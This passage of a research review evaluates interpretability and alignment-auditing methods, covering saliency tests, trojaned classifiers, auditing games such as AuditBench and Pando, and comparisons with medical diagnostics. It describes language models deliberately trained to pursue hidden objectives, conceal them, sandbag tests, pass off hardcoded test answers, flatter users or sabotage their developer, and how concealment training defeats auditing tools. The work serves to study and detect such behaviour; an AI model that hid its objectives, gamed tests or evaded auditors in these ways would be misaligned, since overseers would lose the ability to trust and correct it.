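where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. The best of five methods was SHAP, which estimates contributions by hiding many combinations of features. Its average share was 69%, but the altered region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. With the same correction for chance as in the verbal autopsy studies, SHAP's result is (0.69 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 0.48.

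The methods were often worse at showing that a classifier had relied on the absence of a watermark than on its presence. SHAP also gave less attribution to watermarks in smaller type, although people need the most help with flaws that are hard to see. Results could be even worse on text. In beer reviews where only the choice between "a" and "the" predicted the label, those words received 8.6% of a model's attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

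When r is above 0.5, the bird is informative too, and a classifier may rely on both the bird and the alteration. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing credit, to show that for a perfect classifier, the alteration should receive at least 1.5 − r of the credit, or 70% when r = 0.8. Many maps fell below this minimum.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation method before using it on a real model. Researchers would train a similar model that must use a known feature, then check whether the method finds it. A method that passes this test could still fail on the real model, where the important feature may be of another kind.

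### Flaws that the user does not know about

The researchers in these experiments knew which feature to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and in each dataset they linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

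To confirm the cause, they added the signal to images that the classifier had placed in other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the linked class. They called a classifier "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. This test gives stronger evidence than one on empty backgrounds because it changes one part of an otherwise ordinary image.

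The table shows how similar the saliency maps for tagged images were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The first number in each pair is for a classifier that used the tag, and the second is for one that ignored it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
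| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The methods were fairly good at highlighting the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the classifier ignored it. For dogs, the gradient maps highlighted it slightly more in the second case. The methods therefore had reasonable sensitivity but poor specificity, and the researchers could detect the poor specificity only by testing normal classifiers too. None of the methods reliably detected the blur.

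The team also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user had thought to test for them.

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, and the researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating of a spurious classifier was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. With a warning, it was 2 for people using TCAV and 3 for those using either of the other two. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the explanations were ineffective without a warning, because people did not clearly reject the flawed classifier. However, people using SmoothGrad or TCAV gave it a median rating one point lower than a normal classifier's, which suggests a small benefit.

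*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explainer on unknown spurious signals, and concludes that some may be effective. The two conclusions are compatible, since an explanation may contain information about a flaw without people noticing or acting on it.

### Trojans that people had to identify

A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and an unexpected output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues put 12 trojans into one image classifier. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley emoji, and four to an image in a particular style, such as wood grain. The other four responded to an everyday object. For example, the classifier might label a picture containing a fork as a cicada. The patches and styles produced the planted output in 82% to 100% of images, but the objects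 did so in only 31% to 43%.

The team first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained the patches. Most of the methods struggled to locate a patch better than a simple edge detector did. The team then turned to feature synthesis tools, which need no images of the trigger and instead generate pictures that strongly produce a given output. They showed the results from nine such tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These are the average success rates for three of the tools and for all nine together:

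| Pictures shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Best feature visualisation | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

No tool reached 50% overall, and results varied widely even within a single tool. With the first tool, 99% of people identified a sandwich but only 1% identified jaguar fur. When people saw pictures from all nine tools, they did worse than chance on styles, so the pictures must have led some of them to a wrong option.

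Real debugging would be harder. The tools were given the affected output, while an engineer might have to search all 1,000 of the classifier's categories. People chose from a list that always contained the right answer, and every question concerned a classifier with a trojan, so the study could not measure false alarms. Casper and colleagues also note that models tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. But they caution that a test with 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey is not enough to dismiss a tool.

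### Unit tests with known mechanisms

Later researchers used planted causes to test the internal consistency checks. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compares the results of a new set of these checks, called trend tests, with how well explanation methods performed on a classifier that had a known spurious correlation. It concludes that the tests help users choose a better explanation method, but one classifier is limited evidence for this.

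*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) removes the remaining doubt about what the model has learned by using small networks with weights set by hand, so each mechanism is known exactly. Like unit tests in software, each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, an input of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would to a medical model. A method that multiplies each input by its gradient must give that input a score of zero, and its average squared error was 11.9. Integrated gradients made no error on the same network. All the methods did well on a simple weighted sum, so a method's overall accuracy depends on the mix of mechanisms in the test.

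Comparison with the known mechanisms also revealed a software fault. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had almost none. Lee, Wong and colleagues found that a popular library applied a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error disappeared when they moved the step. Without a known answer, a user would probably have blamed DeepLIFT or believed its explanation.

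Because handmade networks are far simpler than deployed models, the benchmark also includes a small language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. The team made two versions, one of which responded more reliably. For the more reliable version, removing parts of the prompt in turn attributed the response entirely to the trigger word (a score of 1.000), while integrated gradients scored 0.040. For the other version, no method scored above 0.078. Some of that drop may be correct, because a word that does not reliably control the response deserves less credit for it. Researchers therefore need to measure how strongly a planted cause affects the model before scoring an explanation against it.

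## Language models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Many of the behaviours that worry developers are harder to spot than a fixed response to a trigger word. Examples include a habit of flattering users and a slight preference for one country's interests. Researchers use auditing games to test whether anyone can find such behaviours. One team trains a behaviour into a language model, and another tries to identify it without hints. The first team chooses the cause, so it knows the right answer before the audit starts. Researchers call the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Automating Auditing*, an early proposal for such a game, has humans act as judge, attacker and auditor.

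### One objective behind dozens of habits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports a well-known auditing game involving reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human raters. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the attackers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. The attackers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The model's dozens of odd habits therefore had a single cause, a tendency to do whatever it expected a reward model to score highly.

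The other five preferences can be used to check that cause. A model that also acts on them must have learned them from the documents, which would suggest a general objective rather than just 47 separate habits. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* describes a copy built on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. In tests outside its training data, the copy behaved consistently with the general objective.

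*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the methods that worked. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that succeeded in Anthropic's earlier experiments did so by helping the auditor trace the odd behaviour back to the training data, which an auditor without that data could not have done.

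Three wins out of four is also a very uncertain success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 99%. The teams cannot play again to narrow this interval, because they now know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with a game in which one team examined ten models to find those that deliberately did badly on tests. Several interpretability methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. They do not regard this as strong evidence that the methods would have worked in a blinded game.

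An AI agent can repeat an investigation many times with no memory of earlier attempts. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Marks's game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be somewhat high, since the team had also used this game to develop the agent.

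The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one trained without the documents about the Oxford study. The autoencoder may therefore have mainly been an indirect way to search for those documents.

### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text, could reveal the objective directly. They trained the autoencoder on generic text with none of the incriminating documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it had no knowledge of the game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the model treated its own habits as examples of known reward-model biases.

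Without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when given other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder across the response and found texts that linked the chocolate to reward-model bias. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect a habit to its cause, which is what someone explaining a failure needs to do. It did not significantly increase the number of separate habits the agent found.

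The autoencoder still helped when the agent could search all of the training data. When the agent could search only the data from the first stage, which included the Oxford documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Unexpectedly, agents with only the first-stage data outperformed agents with all of the data. The agents with all of the data seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, and spent most of their searches on data from those later stages.

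The set-up gave the autoencoder an advantage it might not have with an unfamiliar model, because the researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer named some of the individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not know the answer would have had less reason to choose the earlier layer.

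The autoencoder also starts as a copy of the model under study, so its weights already contain what the model learned from the documents. The text it produces could draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This makes the text weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment, though it does not matter for winning the game.

The researchers added a clause to the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the earlier rules gave it too little weight. The change is reasonable, but it means the results are not comparable with Bricken's 13%.

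### AuditBench

However often agents play Marks's game, it contains only one planted cause. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* proposes that researchers should build tools that improve an auditing agent's performance on a standard set of test models. The improvement is the tool's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues created AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version always flatters the user, for example, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. A third passes off hardcoded test answers as complete solutions to impossible programming problems.

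The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained it on 40,000 accounts of fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 displayed the behaviour. AuditBench's system prompt then identifies the model as PRISM-4.

At this stage, the models trained on documents disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added a second stage to teach concealment. The milder version trained the models on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The stronger version also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and combined with two levels of concealment training,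 giving 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and won if any of them was right, as judged by another language model. The team ran 16 investigations per model in each configuration, or 896 for each tool. These are some of the overall results:

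| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text outside any conversation, user sampling has it write the user's message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. These tools helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the responses at once.

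The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the models:

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Average uplift from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Transcripts | Milder | +0.9 points (from 33.5% to 34.4%) |
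| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the overall average uplift is close to zero. This is largely because steering towards honesty lowered the success rate by 13 points, while the other four white-box tools raised it by about three points on average. The results for milder concealment may be slightly too favourable, because the team had adjusted its tools using 12 of those models.

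The success of the best black-box tool, text completion with automatic prompts, also depended on the training. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on models trained on transcripts must have been about 31%. The tool suited the half of the benchmark trained on documents especially well because continuing raw text is a natural way to bring out what a model learned from documents. On models with transcripts and stronger concealment, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

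AuditBench's success rate measures sensitivity, because every model has a planted behaviour. It does not penalise wrong guesses. If each successful run contains only one right guess, fewer than 6% of all guesses are right even with the best tool. Some of the others may describe real quirks that the team did not plant, but a developer would have to investigate every guess to find out.

A test needs to include harmless models to measure false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method rarely raises false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would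 still clear both a quarter of the time.

AuditBench investigators also have to discover what the unwanted behaviour is, whereas an engineer working after a failure has already seen it and wants to know its cause. These are different tasks, so a tool could be poor at one and useful for the other.

### When good evidence does not help

A tool can produce the right clue without improving the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues found this when they scored the tools' outputs separately from the investigator's results, asking a language model whether each output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often helped the investigator little or not at all.

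Some of the gap may come from hindsight, because the judge knew the planted behaviour. Its instructions were to reject clues too subtle for an auditor to notice, but knowing the answer makes it hard to assess how noticeable a clue is. The investigation transcripts show other reasons for the gap.

The investigator often barely used its tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried the tool. With prefilling, it tended to supply an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway. Automatic prompts helped because the investigator did not have to think of good inputs itself.

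Other tools distracted the investigator from useful work. One gave it summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated testing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. With these summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It found the model that defers to mistaken users in more runs (41 of 64, compared with 17), but found the one that withholds information to protect animals in fewer (37 of 64, compared with 60). Steering the models towards honesty also distracted the investigator, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

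An investigator who notices a relevant clue still has to form the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the solutions worked only on the given tests. For a model that grows peppier during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

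Tools could help a lot when they gave the investigator a clue that suggested a specific question. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discusses particular legislation. In the version with documents and milder concealment, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder raised the count to eight because its features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools each raised it to 15.

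The uplift in AuditBench therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator using it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues. This also matters when the investigator is a person, because a correct explanation is of little use if the engineer reading it can't recognise it among the tool's other output.

### Traces of the training

AuditBench's models trained on documents may be easier to audit partly because of how the training changed them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on one narrow subject leaves a mark on its activations even when it reads unrelated text. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after the narrow training. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average change:

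δ̄ⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training),

where hⱼ is the activation at token j in a middle layer. They then translated this average into tokens with the logit lens and a related method, and added it to the model's activations to see how its answers changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary" and the steered answers turned into recipes.

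The team gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what each of 33 models had been trained for. The models included some with false beliefs, some trained on bad medical or financial advice, and some with a secret word in a guessing game.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad purpose | Also identified many of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
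| Activation differences alone | 82% | 24% |
| Chat alone with 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with the activation differences and no questions to the model than with 50 questions and no differences. But the tool may be detecting traces of the training used to plant the behaviour more than the behaviour itself. All the texts in a narrow dataset share a theme, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring the original activations along the direction of the average change. The models became worse at predicting their narrow training data, and two of the three tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

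The broad training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. Natural failures caused by such training may therefore lack the trace that makes planted behaviours easy to find. Chen's test of feature labels had a similar flaw, because the way the software built the test revealed some of the answers.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text as possible into the training data. When half the training text was unrelated, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad purpose of the training. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs, slightly in some models and considerably in one, so some of the added difficulty may have come from a weaker behaviour rather than a fainter trace of the training.

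### One behaviour, many ways to plant it

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated those two effects by planting the same behaviour in different ways and adjusting the training until the behaviour appeared about equally often across models. They built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. On test prompts meant to bring out the quirk, nearly all the models with the same quirk and underlying model showed it at a rate within six percentage points of a common reference model's.

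The researchers used seven training methods. Six altered a finished model using documents, transcripts or preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt), each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they added the quirk to the preference data from the model's original training and repeated that stage. This method is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

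They also made 96 more models by distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a "teacher" that has the quirk. One of the students produced incoherent text, so they left it out. They then tested how often an investigator could identify the quirk from an activation oracle's answers about prompts unrelated to it:

| How the model acquired its quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
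| Direct training, quirk inserted into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |

Because the models express their quirks about equally often, these differences must come largely from how the training instilled the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the usual training texts leaves a signature that tools can detect. A student learns the quirk from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may not inherit the signature.

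Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder's result, though only Szablewski's team kept the strength of the behaviour constant. Submarine models trained on synthetic examples were generally harder to interpret than those trained on examples from existing data. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so chance variation between training runs probably does not explain the results.

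The training method that altered the original preference data often produced the hardest cases, but no ranking of the methods held for every quirk, tool and underlying model. Most tools worked best when they could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was planted. Developers often have no such version for a natural failure, because they do not know when the behaviour arose. The models had only about a billion parameters each, and larger models or more serious behaviours could give different results.

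### Spectrum bias in planted cases

The planted models show how large spectrum bias can be. With the same quirks, activation oracles would have a sensitivity of 41% on a benchmark containing only Szablewski's directly trained models, 16% on one containing only distilled models, and 29% on an equal mixture. Similarly, the best tool in AuditBench could have scored about 85% or 31%, depending on whether the benchmark used documents or transcripts.

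Nobody knows how common each kind of AI failure is, so researchers can't adjust their results for the mix as they can adjust an autopsy series for the patients' ages and illnesses. Sheshadri and colleagues say that they do not know which of their training methods best represents future models, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. Reporting a separate rate for each training method at least lets readers see how much the overall rate depends on the mix.

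Planted cases remain valuable because researchers know what they put into the model. When doctors and pathologists disagree, either may be wrong, but in an auditing game the answer key is correct by design. A missed behaviour is therefore almost always the investigator's error, though the grader occasionally makes mistakes. If a tool cannot find a strong behaviour that researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it to find a natural one. Finding a planted behaviour is weaker evidence about the tool, because it may have found a trace that natural failures do not leave.

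The record of what a model was trained on does not show which activations produce the hidden behaviour, so it cannot confirm an explanation of the model's internals. It also identifies only the behaviour the researchers meant to plant.

Some AuditBench models also had an accidental behaviour, which was to continue past the end of an answer and invent the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts of investigations and found this in 20.3% of them, almost all from models with the stronger concealment training. The researchers traced it to the data for that stage, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false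 alarms. The cause of this behaviour was then about as certain as the causes of the planted ones.

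## Comparing tools with what the model says about itself

The investigators in these auditing games could also talk to the model, and sometimes asking it is enough. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on choices made by 100 invented characters. One character, for example, chose between flats using random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training data never stated the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers correlated at about 0.5 with the weights implied by the models' choices. The original models' answers showed almost no correlation. A white-box tool would have added something here only if it recovered the weights more accurately than the trained models' own answers did.

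If an investigator can elicit the cause by prompting the model, success with a tool may show only that the cause was easy to find. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. AuditBench compared its tools with chat alone but did not control how much its models would reveal when questioned. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped uncover facts that models were trained to deny knowing, but prefilling the model's answer worked better.

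### Tests that must add to the patient's history

Doctors usually question the patient before testing, so they have a similar reason to be wary of tests that look good in isolation. *Do you believe in the power of clinical examination?* (Benseñor, 2003) cites a British study of 80 patients in which the patient's history alone accounted for 82.5% of diagnoses. Yet studies commonly evaluate a test by itself, as *Redundancy of single diagnostic test evaluation* (Moons, van Es and colleagues, 1999) points out.

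Sekhri, Feder and colleagues (2008), in *Incremental prognostic value of the exercise electrocardiogram*, measured how much two heart tests improved predictions for 8,176 patients with suspected angina. Patients with an abnormal resting electrocardiogram had a 15% chance of a serious coronary event within six years, compared with 5% for those with a normal one. Although this test looks informative by itself, adding it to the patient's age, sex, diabetes status and type of chest pain hardly improved the predictions.

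Adding an electrocardiogram taken during exercise raised the C statistic from 0.70 to 0.74 among the 4,848 patients with a recorded result. This statistic is the chance that a patient who goes on to have an event receives a higher risk score than one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The combined assessment scores 0.24 above guessing, and the exercise test contributes only 0.04 of that.

### 720 models with hidden rules

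Pando applies the same standard to interpretability tools. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, to decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree from 100,000 examples. The team kept only copies that followed their tree more than 95% of the time.

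A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to state the true reason after each decision, and the rest learned to confidently state a false one. The false reasons came from a second tree that used entirely different fields, so a model that decided by fuel economy might claim to have bought a car because it was second-hand.

Every car has ten fields. Brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition each take one of two values, while year, horsepower, miles per gallon, number of seats and price are numbers. The hidden rule uses between one and four of these fields. An investigator sees ten cars with the model's decisions and must predict its decisions on about 90 others. These are three of the fields for the ten cars shown to one investigator:

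| Miles per gallon | Year | Price | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2009 | $61,135 | Buy |
| 27 | 2018 | $75,485 | Buy |
| 29 | 2006 | $62,395 | Buy |
| 30 | 2009 | $14,929 | Buy |
| 35 | 2014 | $70,831 | Don't buy |
| 45 | 2014 | $46,931 | Don't buy |
| 55 | 2002 | $48,460 | Don't buy |
| 55 | 2017 | $90,743 | Don't buy |
| 58 | 2019 | $40,242 | Don't buy |
| 59 | 2024 | $66,879 | Don't buy |

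The rules are random, so common sense does not help, and this model buys the cars that use the most fuel. A rule based on the year 2009 fits eight of the ten decisions, while "buy if the car does 32 miles per gallon or less" fits all ten. The investigator also had a tool that rated fuel economy as the most important field. The investigator chose the fuel rule and predicted 97% of the other decisions correctly. The remaining errors are probably due to uncertainty about the exact cut-off, which could lie anywhere between 30 and 35 miles per gallon.

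Rules with more fields are much harder to recover from ten examples. One model used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The investigator concluded that this model bought white cars with front-wheel drive, missing the role of horsepower, and got 75% of the predictions right.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 read the ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, then wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the remaining cars. To get a model's own explanation, the researchers wrote its decision followed by "because" and let the model continue the sentence. Every investigator saw the same ten inputs, so no tool could gain an advantage by supplying more examples.

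### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on a tool's contribution. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible investigator with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows the ten examples, the explanation and the new input. If that person learns nothing more about the decision from the output, the tool cannot improve accuracy, even if someone who never asked the model would learn a lot from it. Medical researchers use related quantities, and *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*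 suggests mutual information as a single measure of a test's performance.

The proof assumes an investigator who always picks the more likely answer. Its accuracy is ½ plus the average distance between ½ and its estimated probability of a "yes". A tool can help only by changing those probabilities, so the gain in accuracy cannot exceed their average change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds that change in terms of the information in the tool's output.

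The limit is loose for small gains. An improvement of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats of information (2 × 0.05²), while the result of a fair coin toss contains 0.69. The lower limit of zero on the gain applies only to an ideal investigator, who can ignore a useless tool. A real investigator may be distracted by one, as the AuditBench investigator was.

### When tools helped

The table shows average accuracy on the unseen inputs, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points. Relevance patching is a form of gradient attribution that changes how the gradient is calculated. Circuit tracing maps the chains of internal features that lead from input to output.

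| Added to the ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

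When the models explained themselves truthfully, no tool did better than asking them. Relevance patching still beat the ten decisions alone by 6.4 points, its largest lead of the three conditions. Without the models' explanations for comparison, relevance patching would therefore have looked most successful in the condition where asking worked better than the tool did.

The two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly three to five points when explanations were absent or false. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably improve accuracy in any condition. False explanations lowered accuracy by only about two points, probably because the investigator could check them against the ten decisions.

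Even the gradient methods' gains depend on the baseline. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that did not fit the ten decisions and had the rest vote on each new input. Without using any information from inside the model, it scored 77.1% with no explanations and 78.5% with false ones, about as well as ordinary gradients or slightly better. The program had an unusual advantage, since it was designed for a rule already known to be a decision tree. Still, an investigator who knew what kind of rule to look for could evidently have got some of what the gradients added from the ten decisions alone.

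Relevance patching helped more with naming the right fields than with predicting decisions. The researchers scored the fields named in each proposed rule with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is another name for positive predictive value, here the share of named fields that the true rule uses, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The investigator who found colour and drivetrain but missed horsepower had a precision of 1 and a recall of ⅔, giving an F1 of 0.8. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the average F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. Someone explaining a failure may care more about this gain than about the 4.7 points of accuracy, since the first step is to find which part of the input matters.

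The tool also helped less as the investigator saw more decisions. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were absent or false, and its lead narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50. Tools like this may therefore be most useful when each test of the model is expensive.

The main experiment lacks an important comparison, because investigators received either the model's explanation or a tool's output, never both. The results for truthful models show that asking the model works better than using any one of the tools. They do not show that a tool adds nothing once the investigator has asked, which is what the mathematical limit concerns. Sekhri and colleagues made this comparison for the electrocardiogram by adding it to the medical history. Zhong and colleagues later combined explanations with relevance patching, but report results only for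 models with absent or false explanations.

Ordinary models fall between Pando's conditions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, then had other models predict their answers to slightly different cases. Seeing the first model's explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. It gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason, but chose to swerve into the men when the sexes were reversed.

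An investigator usually cannot tell in advance which of a model's explanations are false. Relevance patching was about equally accurate in all three of Pando's conditions, so it might serve as a check on those explanations. Zhong and colleagues did not measure how often it would expose a false one.

### What the unsuccessful tools detected

Zhong and colleagues argue that the unsuccessful tools mostly picked up what the input contained, whether or not it affected the decision. One model's decisions about cars depended only on whether the car was new or used. For a used BMW, the strongest sparse-autoencoder features in a late layer concerned car models and the BMW brand, and these would probably have been active whatever the rule was. Relevance patching ranked the car's condition first, narrowly ahead of its price.

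To test this account, the team calculated how strongly each tool pointed to each of the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. They measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field's identity and how much from whether the model's rule used the field. These shares were 3% and 56% for relevance patching, and 47% and 2% for the logit lens. The logit lens's output therefore mainly reflected the names of the fields. Sparse autoencoder scores distinguished fields in the rule from the others no better than chance.

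Tools that turn activations into text can have the same weakness. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two of them on questions such as which currency is used in a country named in the input. With one language model, the better tool answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same score the model got by reading the input. With another, the tool scored 61% and the model scored 68% by reading the input. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the input from the activations, so a tool could answer correctly by recovering the text and using its own general knowledge.

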